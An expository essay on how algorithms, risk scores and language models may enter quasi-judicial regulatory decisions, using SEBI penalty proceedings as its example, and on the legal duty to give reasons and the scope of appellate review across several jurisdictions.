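# Accountability and legitimacy of regulatory decisions shaped by algorithms: from the officer's reasons to the appeal

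## What is a quasi-judicial order, and where can an algorithm enter it?

A quasi-judicial order is a decision by a body other than a court that finds facts, applies law to them and settles a party's rights or liabilities. A customs officer who confiscates goods makes one, and so does a securities regulator that fines a trader. The officials who make these orders are usually not judges, and the law allows this largely because a higher body can correct their mistakes. That body works mostly from documents, namely the order, the reasons in it, and the record, meaning the evidence, submissions and notes that were before the decision-maker.

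Public authorities now use software for parts of this work. An algorithm-assisted decision is one that a person signs after software has selected, scored, recommended or drafted part of it. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* cites a newspaper investigation, which found that 140 of 408 British councils were using algorithms in 2019. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites a 2024 National Audit Office survey in which few government bodies had deployed AI widely, but 70% were piloting it or planning to use it. Algorithm-assisted decisions create a legal difficulty because the papers that the higher body reads may not include everything that produced the order.

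### What makes an order quasi-judicial

In *Indian National Congress (I) vs Institute Of Social Welfare & Ors* (Khare, 2002), the Supreme Court of India drew a test from older cases. A decision is quasi-judicial if a statute empowers the authority to act, the act prejudices the person concerned, and the statute requires the authority to act judicially, which in practice means making an inquiry and hearing the person first. There need not be two rival parties, since the contest can be between the authority and that person. Where two parties do bring rival claims, that is normally enough to make the decision quasi-judicial. The Court held that the Election Commission's registration of political parties is quasi-judicial because the Commission has to consider each application, hear the party and apply the statute.

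A court judgment differs mainly in who gives it and how. The judge stands outside both sides and follows the law of evidence, whereas a quasi-judicial officer often works for the same organisation that brings the allegation and follows a looser procedure. A general rule, such as a cap on brokers' fees, binds everyone it covers from then on and settles nobody's individual case. (American lawyers mark this divide with the words "rulemaking" and "adjudication".)

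A purely administrative act is harder to distinguish from a quasi-judicial one. According to Khare, policy and expediency govern an administrative decision, while a quasi-judicial authority has to follow the rules. *Province of Bombay v Advani* (1950, reproduced on the legal database Indian Kanoon) gives an example of an administrative decision. The government of Bombay had requisitioned a flat and allotted it to a refugee. The judges held, by four to two, that the government was acting administratively when it decided that the flat was needed for a public purpose.

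Classifying an order as quasi-judicial can affect whether the authority may undo it and whether it must give reasons. Under India's General Clauses Act, an authority can rescind its own rules and executive orders. Khare held that this power does not extend to quasi-judicial orders, which the authority can revisit only if a statute expressly allows review, or in narrow cases such as fraud. Correction therefore has to come mostly from a higher body. In the United Kingdom, Sales notes that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but that the law usually implies one for quasi-judicial decisions.

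Still, the border between administrative and quasi-judicial power is blurred. Hegde (1969), in *A.K. Kraipak and Ors. Vs. Union of India (UOI) and Ors*, called it "quite thin". To classify a power, courts were to look at its nature, who holds it, the legal framework around it, the consequences of its use and how the law expects the holder to use it. The Supreme Court then assumed that the power in that case, choosing officers for the Indian Forest Service, was administrative, and still required it to be used fairly.

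### A securities penalty from first alert to remand

Software can enter a quasi-judicial case by selecting it, scoring it, recommending an outcome, drafting the text, or deciding the case alone. A penalty from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, passes through every stage where software can enter.

Something first has to bring a case to SEBI's notice. An unusual movement in the share price drew its attention to the taxi company Mega Corporation, as Justice Narasimha recounted in a Supreme Court judgment. A whistleblower's complaints in 2022 alerted it to Sadhna Broadcast, according to SCC Online's *Read why Securities Appellate Tribunal granted relief to Naman Broadcasting*. A program can watch for odd price movements across the whole market, and the volume of trading makes some automation hard to avoid. "We cannot add a manual check for every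 new transaction," SEBI's chairman said in a speech on the regulator's priorities, which Financial Express' *FE BFSI Summit 2026* (2026) reported. Sales gives a British example of selection: the Department for Work and Pensions has used an opaque algorithm to choose which claims to investigate for universal credit, a welfare benefit. Selection does not decide anyone's liability, but a case that the program passes over never gets a file, so appeals will not reveal what it missed.

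An investigating officer then collects trading records, messages and statements. At this stage, software can attach a risk score, which is a model's estimate of how likely a case is to belong to a category such as fraud. The UK Home Office's "visa streaming" tool similarly graded visa applications for risk, and according to Sales, the ratings significantly affected the outcomes. The score can be passed on with the file to the person who decides the case. At SEBI that person is an adjudicating officer, and PRS Legislative Research's *The Securities Markets Code, 2025*, a brief on a pending Bill, gives the minimum rank as Division Chief.

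The Government of India's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Procedure for Holding Inquiry and Imposing Penalties) Rules* (1995) set out the procedure from this point. The officer sends the trader a show-cause notice describing the nature of the alleged offence and allowing at least 14 days to explain why an inquiry should not be held. If the answer does not settle the matter, the officer sends a second notice setting a hearing date. At the hearing, the officer explains the alleged offence and the provisions involved, and the trader, with or without a lawyer, can produce documents and evidence. The officer can summon witnesses and does not have to follow the Evidence Act. If the trader does not attend, the officer may proceed after recording the reasons for doing so.

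A language model can draft the notice, transcribe the hearing or summarise a long written reply. A summary that omits an argument can leave the officer unaware that the trader made it, so even this seemingly clerical work can affect the decision. The risk grows when one adjudicating officer takes over a case from another, as happened before a 2026 SEBI order on options trading.

The officer then issues the order, which must be in writing, name the provisions breached, contain "brief reasons", and carry a date and the officer's signature. To set the penalty, the officer must consider the trader's gain (where quantifiable), the loss to investors, and whether the default was repeated. Software could estimate the gain and the loss, recommend a penalty in line with past orders, and draft the whole order around it, but weighing those factors remains a matter of judgment.

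A recommendation can do harm even when somebody else has the last word, as the *Kraipak* judgment shows, though it long predates algorithmic recommendations. A candidate for the Forest Service sat on the board that ranked his rivals. The board only recommended, and a separate commission advised on the final list. The Court still struck down the selections, because the board's view must have influenced the commission. The other board members swore that the candidate had not influenced them. Justice Hegde could not believe that they had "functioned like computers", and replied that they were probably unaware of how far he had influenced them.

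Software can also decide alone, with no officer considering the individual case. A late-filing fee of a set amount per day is the easiest example to picture. But Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision has a legal basis. Williams (2021) concluded that to make such decisions, a public authority would need specific legislation that also sets out protections for the person affected.

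After issuing the order, the officer can correct only slips, such as typing errors, that can be detected without long reasoning. Any other error must be taken to the Securities Appellate Tribunal. Section 15T of the SEBI Act, as reproduced by Indian Kanoon, gives the trader 45 days from receiving the order to appeal, and the tribunal may confirm, modify or set aside the order. The tribunal's decision can be appealed to the Supreme Court, but Narasimha (2022) held in the Mega Corporation judgment that this appeal is limited to questions of law. The tribunal is therefore ordinarily the last body to examine the facts, and if it misses a factual error hidden inside a score, the error will probably never be found.

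In March 2026, Narasimha and Aradhe (2026) directed that neither SEBI nor the tribunal should rely on outside enquiry reports that formed no part of SEBI's investigation and enquiry. It is an open question whether the same ban would cover a risk score bought from a vendor.

The tribunal can also order a remand, which sends the case back for a fresh decision. In July 2025, SEBI's officer made an order against five people over alleged share-price manipulation through Telegram channels. The tribunal sent the case back, and the *Adjudication order in the matter of Darshan Orna Limited* (2026) followed. The process can take much longer, as when the *Adjudication order in the matter of Incap Financial Services Limited* (2026) replaced orders of April 2020 that the tribunal had set aside in October 2023. Remand is slow even for one case, and a faulty program can put the same mistake into many cases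 at once.

Parties can disagree about whether a regulator's decision is open to appeal. In January 2026 SEBI directed a bidder for the company TruCap to go ahead with an offer to shareholders that the bidder wanted to withdraw. SEBI's counsel argued that the communication was not an appealable order. According to The Free Press Journal's *SAT quashes SEBI's cryptic directive, allows withdrawal of TruCap open offer*, the tribunal heard the appeal anyway and sent the matter back because SEBI had ignored the submissions made to it.

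The Securities Markets Code, a December 2025 Bill, may change parts of this scheme. It would bar anyone who investigated a case from adjudicating it, and would leave the procedure to SEBI's own regulations. PRS Legislative Research points out that the Bill itself does not require even brief reasons. A parliamentary committee reported on the Bill in July 2026 (Joseph, 2026, *The Securities Markets Code, 2025*).

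### Formulas, trained models and language models

The word "algorithm" covers very different things. Williams uses it broadly to mean any well-defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs, which includes a decision tree that an official draws on paper. The simplest computer programs in government are fixed formulas of this sort, in which people write every "if this, then that" rule. There can be many rules, but anyone with access can trace how a given input led to a given result.

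Developers train a statistical model on past cases, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. Sales explains that in older statistical methods, people choose the variables, and each variable gets a coefficient that shows how much it contributes to the output. Newer learning algorithms find their own patterns. A neural network passes the input through layers of connected nodes, and no single node corresponds to a consideration that a lawyer would recognise.

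Developers can test such a model without understanding its inner workings, but its accuracy can be measured in several ways. Williams imagines a program that must pick out the suns from a set of 14 suns and nine lightning bolts. It picks seven shapes, four of which are suns.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Suns that the program finds | 4 of 14 |
| Specificity | Bolts that it correctly rejects | 6 of 9 |
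| Precision | Picks that really are suns | 4 of 7 |
| Accuracy | All shapes that it classifies correctly | 10 of 23 |

For a person under suspicion, the most relevant figure is precision, the share of flagged people who are guilty. It drops sharply when the offence is rare. Suppose that 10 trading accounts in 1,000 manipulate prices, and that a model catches nine in ten manipulators and clears nine in ten honest traders. It will flag nine manipulators and 99 honest traders. A flagged account then has a one-in-twelve chance of being guilty, although the model classifies 90% of all accounts correctly.

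A language model is also a trained statistical model, but it works with text. It learns which words tend to follow which from a large body of writing, then composes an answer piece by piece, adding a likely continuation each time. Further training makes its answers more useful. A fraud model's number is unlikely to be mistaken for an explanation, but a language model produces paragraphs that read like an officer's reasons, whether or not they match how anyone decided the case. It can also produce a hallucinated citation, which is a legal authority that it has invented or misdescribed.

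### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque if the affected person, the officer or the reviewer cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sales traces opacity to three causes. The first is deliberate secrecy, typically to protect a supplier's intellectual property. Regulators also have their own motive for secrecy, since a trader who knows what triggers an alert can trade in ways that avoid it. The second is lack of technical skill, because most officers, litigants and judges cannot read the code even if they are allowed to inspect it. The third is complexity so great that even the system's designers cannot work out why it produced a particular result.

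The distinction matters because different causes of opacity need different remedies. A court can order disclosure and restrict who sees the material, and an expert can explain code to a judge. Neither step helps much when experts cannot understand the model either. The causes can also occur together, and they do not correspond neatly to types of program. A simple formula that an agency keeps secret, for example, is as opaque to the person it affects as a neural network is.

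### Accountability and legitimacy

Accountability means that someone must answer for a decision and that someone else can correct it. In the SEBI procedure, the officer who signs the order answers for it, and the tribunal can correct it. Software can make it harder to hold someone answerable. Sales observes that with learning systems, the machine seems to stand between any human agency and what the machine does. The officer can say that the score came from the model, the supplier is not a party to the case, and nobody can hold the model itself accountable.

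Legitimacy is a separate matter and has two senses. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide, which comes from a valid legal power exercised through a fair procedure. In *Kraipak*, the procedure was unfair because a man with a stake in the ranking had helped to draw it up, and the Court never asked whether the board had picked the best foresters. Perceived legitimacy is acceptance by the people whom the decision affects, and researchers can measure it with surveys and experiments. People may accept a system that has no legal basis or distrust one that is lawful and careful. Sales is concerned with normative legitimacy, and claims that for some decisions it may depend on the transparency of the process as much as on the decision itself. An opaque model can therefore weaken the legitimacy of a decision even when its answer is right.

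A law can also change a regulator's accountability without changing its legitimacy. Under the Securities Markets Code, SEBI would still have the lawful power to refuse a firm registration, but the firm could no longer appeal to the tribunal and would have to petition a High Court instead.

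## Why must the deciding officer give reasons?

Reasons explain how the evidence in an order led to the decision. If an officer records only that a trader bought shares on three dates and must pay a million rupees, the reader cannot tell why the purchases were wrong or why the penalty is that amount. A reasoned order, known in Indian law as a speaking order, explains both, as well as why the party's main arguments failed.

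Judges and official committees have defended the duty to give reasons with five arguments, often combining several. Some work only if the stated reasons are the ones that actually led the officer to the decision. Others require only that the reasons be sound, or that the authority stand by them later. An officer who follows a risk score can still write sound reasons that never mention it, so software mainly threatens the arguments that depend on the officer stating the real reasons.

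### Five arguments, and how much candour each needs

The Franks Committee, which reviewed Britain's tribunals in 1957, believed that having to write down reasons improves decisions, because officials are then more likely to have thought the decision through. The Supreme Court of India quoted the committee in *S.N. Mukherjee v. Union of India* (1990) and also cited *Woolcombers*, an Indian labour case, on unconscious bias. An official who has to search for reasons will discard those that a reasonable reader would reject. This improves the decision only if the search can still change the result. In 1986 Gibbs, the Chief Justice of Australia, found it hard to see how anything done after a decision could affect its fairness. His colleague Deane thought that officials who formulate and provide reasons are less likely to act arbitrarily, presumably because they know from the start that they will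 have to explain themselves. Deane's view assumes that the reasons come from the officer's own deliberation and take some effort to produce.

The losing party also learns why it lost. According to the Franks Committee, this allows people to judge whether they have good grounds of appeal and what case they will have to meet. Unsound reasons still serve that purpose, since they can be challenged on appeal. So do reasons that aren't the true ones, provided that the appeal body holds the authority to what it wrote. But people also use reasons to decide what to do next, and for that they need the true ones. Lord Bridge, in a passage that Lord Brown reproduced in the House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), described a developer who cannot tell from a refusal whether some other scheme would succeed. If a council says it objects to a building's height but really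 objects to the tenant, a developer who lowers the building to meet the stated objection has wasted the money.

A third argument is that reasons expose mistakes. In *Travancore Rayon Ltd. v. Union of India* (1969), the Supreme Court of India said that a party should have the chance to show that the reasons "which persuaded the authority" were wrong. This argument depends more than any other on the officer giving the real reasons. Suppose an officer penalises a trader because of a high risk score, but writes an order about the timing of the trades. The trader will argue about timing, and an error in the score will go uncorrected. An appeal tribunal that can rehear the whole case has some protection, because it can ask whether the evidence supports the penalty, whatever the officer's real reasons were. A court on judicial review does not decide the case again, so it depends more on the officer's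 honesty.

Reasons make it possible to compare like cases, provided the authority states them generally enough to fit the next case and then applies them there. If an officer halves one trader's penalty and cites the trader's cooperation, the next cooperative trader can ask for the same reduction, even if the officer's real reason was different. A false reason causes harm over a series of cases. If officers actually favor large brokers but cite cooperation as the reason, small traders who cooperate will still pay the full penalty, and the stated reason will not explain the pattern.

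The last argument is that officials owe a justification to the people they bind. Justice Subba Rao wrote in a 1960s dissent, which later Indian judgments adopted, that "the least a tribunal can do is to disclose its mind." On a modest view, sound reasons are enough to meet this duty, because a trader has little to complain about if the evidence against them is clear. The philosopher Seth Lazar takes a more demanding view, discussed below.

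### The duty in Indian law

India's best-known statement of the duty comes from a dispute about import tax. In 1961 Siemens imported 4,000 German motors and paid 15% on them as parts of textile machinery. Customs officers then demanded 20%, the rate for electric motors in general. Siemens replied that the motors were specially designed for spinning rayon and useless for anything else. About three years later an Assistant Collector confirmed the demand without giving reasons. The Collector added only that the motors and the spinning frames they were meant to drive had come from different countries under different contracts. The Government of India saw no reason to interfere. Bhagwati (1976) pointed out in *Siemens Engineering & Manufacturing Co. of India Limited v. Union of India* that none of the three had disputed the company's account of its motors. The Court accepted that account, ruled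 for Siemens and ordered a refund.

The company had already won when Bhagwati turned to the quality of the orders. He wrote that every quasi-judicial order must be supported by reasons. Like the right to be heard, he said, this rule is a basic principle of natural justice, the courts' name for the minimum rules of fair procedure. "Mere pretence of compliance" would not satisfy it. He wanted the Collector to say enough to show that he had properly considered the company's case, though he did not expect officers to write like judges.

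Indian law was still inconsistent before *Mukherjee*. In 1968, in a case about a court-martial, the Supreme Court had denied that any general principle required every statutory tribunal to give reasons. Five judges of the Court reconsidered the question in *Mukherjee*. A court-martial had dismissed an army officer, the Chief of the Army Staff had confirmed the sentence, and the central government had rejected the officer's petition. The officer argued that the Chief and the government should have recorded their reasons. The Court held that authorities exercising quasi-judicial functions must give reasons unless a statute removes the duty, expressly or by necessary implication. The duty applies even where no appeal or review is available, because reasons not only help a higher court but also make it more likely that the authority considered the case and leave less room for arbitrary decisions.

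The army officer still lost. The Army Rules required a court-martial to record its finding simply as "guilty" or "not guilty", and to give reasons only when it recommended mercy. The judges inferred that the law did not require reasons for anything else. On this approach, the duty to give reasons remains when a statute merely fails to mention it. If Parliament passes the Securities Markets Code without the words "brief reasons", SEBI's officers will probably still have to give reasons, unless the rest of the Code implies otherwise.

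In *Kranti Associates v Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010), the Supreme Court set aside a consumer commission's dismissal of a case because the commission had given only a few lines of reasoning, and it summarised earlier rulings in a list of principles. Under these principles, reasons must be cogent, clear and succinct, and "rubber-stamp reasons" do not count. The list also requires candour, because the Court reasoned that nobody can know whether decision-makers are following precedent unless they are open about how they reached a result. *Kranti* thus requires decision-makers to give their real reasons, whereas some earlier judgments could be read as requiring only adequate ones.

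The duty to give reasons also has a statutory source. In an essay on automated decisions, Agarwal cites section 4(1)(d) of the Right to Information Act 2005, which obliges public authorities to give affected people the reasons for administrative and quasi-judicial decisions. Agarwal also relies on *Madhyamam Broadcasting*, in which the Supreme Court applied a proportionality test to limits on procedural rights, including the right to reasons. A limit must pursue a legitimate aim, have a rational connection to it, restrict the right no more than an equally effective alternative would, and not harm the person more than it benefits the public. Agarwal infers that an authority may not use an opaque model where a more interpretable one would work equally well. This inference extends the ruling, which did not concern software.

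### Other legal systems

Since English common law has no general duty to give reasons, Parliament has imposed one piecemeal. After the Franks report, an Act of 1958 required listed tribunals and ministers to give reasons on request. In the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), Lord Carnwath complained that it is hard to find a coherent approach in planning law. Councils have long had to give reasons for refusing planning permission, apparently because the applicant can appeal. Until 2003 they had no statutory duty to give reasons for granting it, even when many neighbours had objected.

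Judges have added exceptions. Oxford University Press' teaching notes *Reasons* describe a board that carried out a judicial function and whose decisions could not be appealed. The Court of Appeal required it to give reasons because nobody could otherwise judge whether its decisions were lawful. In *Doody* (1993), prisoners serving mandatory life sentences challenged the minimum terms that the Home Secretary had set before they could seek parole. The House of Lords quashed those decisions as unfair. In *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council and Another*, Elias, Patten and Sales (2017) required a council to explain a grant of planning permission, relying on good administration and the need for transparency. Later that year the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Dover* that the circumstances of a decision can create a common-law duty to give reasons, according to Local Government Lawyer's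 *Giving reasons for planning decisions*.

Indian judges have treated a right of appeal as making reasons more necessary, since the appellate body needs reasons to review, while the English court that dealt with the board treated the lack of an appeal as a ground for requiring them. These positions are compatible if the underlying concern is that someone outside the authority should be able to check the decision, by whatever route the law provides.

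Elsewhere, the duty to give reasons depends more on statute. Australia's High Court rejected a general common-law duty in 1986, in the case where Gibbs voiced his doubt. But a federal Act of 1977 already allowed people entitled to seek review of a decision to request a written statement of the findings, evidence and reasons, which the decision-maker had to supply within 28 days. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires formal decisions to include findings and reasons on all material issues of fact, law and discretion. The judges in *Mukherjee* thought India's approach was closer to the American one than to the English.

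Canada has tied reasons most closely to the lawfulness of the outcome. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), a registrar had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. She relied on an exception for the children of foreign government employees, without addressing strong arguments that it covered only people with diplomatic privileges. The Supreme Court of Canada held the decision unreasonable and called for a "culture of justification" in public administration. Where the law requires reasons, the Court held, the decision-maker must justify the outcome through the reasons given, so a decision can fail even if its outcome could be justified on other grounds.

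In the European Union, Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration. The EU courts treat this duty as separate from whether the reasons are right. An institution that clearly states a mistaken reason has complied with the duty, but the court can still annul the act because of the mistake.

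### What adequate reasons contain

*Travancore Rayon* shows why an officer cannot just write "reply considered". Excise officers had charged the company about 489,000 rupees on a lacquer it used to make cellulose film moisture-proof. The company denied that the lacquer was the taxable kind, and a research laboratory disagreed with the government's chemical examiner about it. The Collector held two hearings and wrote 18 pages against the company. The central government then rejected the company's further challenge on what appeared to be a printed form, stating that it had "carefully considered the points made by the applicant(s)" and saw no justification for interfering.

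The Supreme Court of India set this order aside and sent the case back. The order did not show which official had considered the matter, what points that official had considered, or why those points had failed. The same wording could have been used for any applicant. An officer who writes "reply considered" claims to have thought about the reply but does not disclose the reasoning, so the losing party has nothing to refute.

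The government's lawyer argued that a bare dismissal adopts the reasons in the order below, but the Court did not accept this. Yet *Mukherjee* later allowed an appellate authority to give no separate reasons when it agrees with those below. The two rulings are hard to reconcile. Subba Rao's position is probably the best resolution: a higher authority may adopt earlier reasons, but should do so expressly, and only if they are adequate. An officer making the original order has no earlier reasons to adopt, and so has a heavier duty to give reasons.

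Adequate reasons can be short. In *Tarachand Khatri*, the Supreme Court of India refused to treat an order as unreasoned merely because it was brief. But officers must identify the points in dispute and resolve them. Under Lord Brown's standard in *South Bucks*, quoted in Estates Gazette's *PP 2010/136* (2010), readers must be able to understand why the matter was decided as it was and what the conclusions were on the "principal important controversial issues".

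*South Bucks* shows that adequate reasons can be short. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy, had lived for years without planning permission in a mobile home on protected land. An inspector refused her permission in 1998, but a later inspector granted it. He explained that the council's sites had some space in 1998 but now had none, and that her health had become much worse. He found that these facts, together with her status as a Gypsy, were special enough to outweigh the policy against building there. The Court of Appeal wanted "a much fuller analysis" and quashed the permission. The House of Lords restored it because the inspector had stated what had changed, what weight he gave it and why he differed from his predecessor. In English planning cases, challengers must also show that a gap in the reasons has substantially prejudiced them.

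A long document can still fail to give adequate reasons, as the *Dover* case shows. A council committee approved 521 homes in a protected landscape, although its planning officers had recommended only 365 in a report of about 135 pages. The permission ran to more than 50 pages, with 183 conditions, but had no formal statement of why the council granted it. According to the minutes, some members believed that effective screening could minimise the harm to the landscape. The officers had advised that screening would become largely ineffective over time, and nobody recorded why the members disagreed. HSF Kramer's *Public bodies reasoning must leave no room for genuine doubt* (2018) summarises the ruling as requiring reasons that leave no "genuine doubt" about what an authority has decided and why. When the defect goes to the heart of the justification, the court has to quash the permission.

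These cases suggest that an officer writing a SEBI penalty order should set out each allegation and the trader's answer to it, state which evidence settled the point, identify the legal rule, and explain the size of the penalty. An officer who had a risk score should be able to do all this without citing the score as proof, unless the score itself can count as a reason, which is a separate question.

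### Lazar on explanation to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that officials owe reasons mainly to the political community, whereas lawyers usually think an authority owes them to the losing party. He starts from the idea that power over other people always needs justifying, because it threatens their liberty, equality and collective control over their shared life. To justify their power, people who govern must achieve good results, use power in the right way and have the right to use it.

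Citizens can hold officials to these standards only if they can find out whether officials are meeting them. Lazar therefore proposes a publicity requirement, under which a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that power is being used legitimately and with proper authority. He illustrates it with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. When a constable orders someone to pick up litter, nobody can confirm that the constable holds the office, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

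This is why Lazar does not think sound reasons are enough. A justification shows that a decision was permissible, while an explanation shows how and why somebody made it. A regulator that picked traders to punish by lot might happen to pick only guilty ones. It could then justify every penalty, but it could not explain any of them without revealing that it had no right to choose them that way. Explanation is also most useful when the decision was wrong, because the regulator then has no good justification to offer.

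Critics reply that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that in medicine, researchers can run trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. These conditions are often missing when officials use predictions to exercise power. For example, nobody can observe whether a defendant held in custody would have offended if released. Lazar's answer is persuasive for that kind of prediction, but weaker for a program that only adds up a tax bill, because anyone can check the result.

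Lazar's argument also does not guarantee the losing party an explanation, because a duty to the community does not require officials to explain every decision. They could meet it by explaining the system as a whole, or by being able to explain a decision when asked. In sensitive cases, they could explain themselves to elected representatives in private. A trader facing a penalty, however, needs the reasons for that penalty in time to appeal. The Indian cases protect this interest directly, so Lazar's theory is better seen as an addition to them than as their foundation.

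### Are stated reasons just rationalisations?

Sceptics doubt that reasons reveal much about how officials decide. An officer may follow instinct, habit or a superior's hint, and afterwards write whatever reasons an appeal body is likely to accept. Even Subba Rao accepted that a speaking order might "at its worst be at least a plausible one". Officers also learn from each ruling on the adequacy of reasons which phrases survive a challenge, and can paste them into the next order. If human reasons are mostly invented afterwards, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

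Lazar rejects this gloomy view of human reasoning, but his better reply is that much of an explanation doesn't depend on knowing what anyone was thinking. Officials can show what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what reasons they gave, whether they treated like cases alike and who had authority to decide. Other people can check most of this against documents.

A stated reason also commits the authority, even if it is a rationalisation. In the Siemens case, perhaps the Collector did not care that the motors had come under a separate contract. But once he had written that reason down, the Court could see that it had nothing to do with what kind of motors they were. The Assistant Collector wrote nothing, so the Court had no reasoning of his to examine. The commitment matters more because courts usually limit an authority's ability to offer a better reason later, and because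 other parties can cite the reason in their own cases.

Having to commit to a reason stops an officer from making orders that no plausible reason could support, but many choices have plausible reasons on both sides. An officer deciding between a penalty of 500,000 rupees and one of a million could often defend either. If prejudice or a risk score determined the choice, the order might still be clear, complete and consistent with the evidence, without revealing that influence. To detect it, a reviewer would need to compare many orders or see what the officer had seen before deciding.

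## What does an appellate body check?

An appellant has to identify one of a limited set of errors recognised by law, each tied to a particular part of the order, such as the legal rule, the findings of fact or the penalty. The higher body's powers determine how closely it examines that part. A tribunal hearing a full appeal can usually replace the officer's view with its own, while a court on judicial review decides only whether the decision was lawful, fair and rational.

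### Six errors and the parts of an order they affect

An officer who applies the wrong legal test undermines the rest of the order. SRBC, an accounting firm, was auditing the listed company Infibeam Avenues when it mistakenly emailed Infibeam's financial information to another client. It sent an employee to meet the recipient and had the email deleted. SEBI's adjudicating officer still fined the firm a million rupees in 2022, and SEBI argued that the insider-trading regulations required a mechanism to prevent such mistakes. The Securities Appellate Tribunal found no such requirement in the regulation and called SEBI's reading "imaginary and unsustainable", according to *SAT imposes costs on SEBI for passing another mechanical order*, a Bar & Bench column by a former SEBI officer. The tribunal cancelled the fine, awarded costs of 100,000 rupees against SEBI and advised its officials to show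 restraint in passing "mechanical orders". The tribunal was objecting to officials who penalise every breach without looking at the circumstances, and no software was involved.

The next error is finding a fact without evidence. A whistleblower accused Rajesh Mokashi, who ran the credit rating agency CARE Ratings, of interfering in ratings to help clients who paid higher fees. A retired Supreme Court judge, B.N. Srikrishna, investigated for the agency and found no evidence of interference. In April 2023 SEBI nevertheless barred Mokashi for two years from associating with any SEBI-registered intermediary. It relied heavily on WhatsApp messages, according to a column in Bar & Bench by a lawyer who had represented Mokashi's co-accused.

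The tribunal quashed the ban in June 2025. Moneylife's *SAT Tears into SEBI's Proceedings against CARE Rating's Ex-MD&CEO Rajesh Mokashi* (2025) reports that a SEBI board member had said Srikrishna examined only whether interference changed the final ratings, when Srikrishna had in fact asked whether any interference took place. SEBI's key witnesses had also denied under cross-examination that Mokashi pressured them. In the Supreme Court of India's *Securities and Exchange Board of India Versus Rajesh Mokashi* (2026), the judges found no error of fact or law in the tribunal's conclusions but cancelled the 500,000 rupees in costs it had awarded against SEBI. The same judgment barred reliance on outside enquiry reports, so the result presumably rests on the witnesses' answers and not on Srikrishna's findings.

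Officers can also err in what they consider. SEBI barred Sanjay Gupta, a shareholder in the listed company Supreme Tex Mart, from trading before it had heard him. It took almost a year to deal with his application and then confirmed the ban. The tribunal found that SEBI had failed to consider evidence, and awarded him costs, as Moneylife's *SAT Imposes Rs50,000 Cost on SEBI for 'Mechanically' Passing an Ex-parte Order* reports. An officer can also err by relying on something irrelevant, as the customs Collector did when he cited the separate contracts for Siemens's motors, or by leaving a party's argument unanswered, as in *Travancore Rayon*.

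Finally, a penalty can be too heavy for the breach. SEBI fined Piramal Enterprises and its directors for sharing confidential news of a sale with Anand Piramal, who held no post in the company. The tribunal found that he needed to know because he had to sign a non-compete agreement as part of the deal. It added that even when someone has broken a rule, SEBI should try remedial measures before punishment.

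Software can introduce any of these errors:

| Error | Part of the order | How software could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal test | Statement of the rule | A language model misdescribes a regulation |
| Finding without evidence | Findings of fact | The officer treats a risk score as proof |
| Relevant matter ignored | Weighing of the material | A summary omits a document that helps the trader |
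| Irrelevant matter used | Weighing of the material | A model counts something that the statute excludes |
| Argument unanswered | Reply to submissions | A template produces the same reply for everyone |
| Disproportionate penalty | Penalty | A recommended figure misses an unusual circumstance |

An appellant can find most of these errors by comparing the order with the record. An irrelevant factor inside a model is harder to find, because the officer who signed the order may not know about it either.

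### Full appeal, judicial review and deference

The Bombay Dyeing case shows how far a full appeal can go. The company had recorded about 24.9 billion rupees of revenue from bulk sales of flats to a closely linked firm, although it had received only 7.5% of that sum. SEBI concluded that the company had inflated its profits. In January 2026 the tribunal overturned SEBI's orders by two votes to one, with the presiding judge dissenting. According to SEBI's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the majority accepted that the sales were genuine, partly because the firm had later sold some of the flats to final buyers. A court on judicial review might well have found that the evidence could support either view and left SEBI's orders in place.

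The tribunal has this freedom because Parliament put no limit on its powers. In the Supreme Court of India's *National Securities Depository Ltd. Vs. Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2017), Justice Nariman repeated an earlier ruling that the tribunal "exercises all the jurisdiction as that of the Board". That ruling also answered the argument that judges should leave securities questions to specialists, since the tribunal is an expert body, as SEBI is.

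SEBI can also appeal to the Supreme Court, but only on questions of law. Terrascope raised money from investors for stated purposes and then spent it on other things. The tribunal cancelled SEBI's penalties because shareholders had later approved the change. In March 2026 the Supreme Court restored SEBI's case, holding that a shareholders' resolution cannot make an illegal act lawful.

On judicial review, courts look for much the same errors under broader headings. English judges ask whether a decision was illegal, irrational or procedurally unfair. American judges set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the US road-safety regulator had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that the belts would do much good. It had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court sent the matter back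 to the regulator and asked for a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

How much judges defer depends on which part of the decision is challenged. An American court usually accepts a finding of fact from a formal hearing if a reasonable person could have reached it on the evidence, even if the judge would have decided otherwise. American judges now decide questions of law for themselves, because *Loper Bright* (2024) ended a 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In Canada, the standard also depends on how the case reaches court. Under *Vavilov*, a court hearing a statutory appeal corrects any error of law but overturns a finding of fact only for a clear and decisive mistake. If there is no statutory appeal, the court normally asks only whether the decision was reasonable. Indian courts on judicial review have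 traditionally interfered only with penalties that shock the conscience, whereas SEBI's tribunal can substitute a smaller fine.

Judges defer most to an agency's scientific and technical predictions, on the argument that specialists understand the subject better than a judge does. That argument is much weaker when an officer has copied a figure from a supplier's model that nobody at the agency understands, because no official has used any expertise.

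### Reasons supplied after the decision

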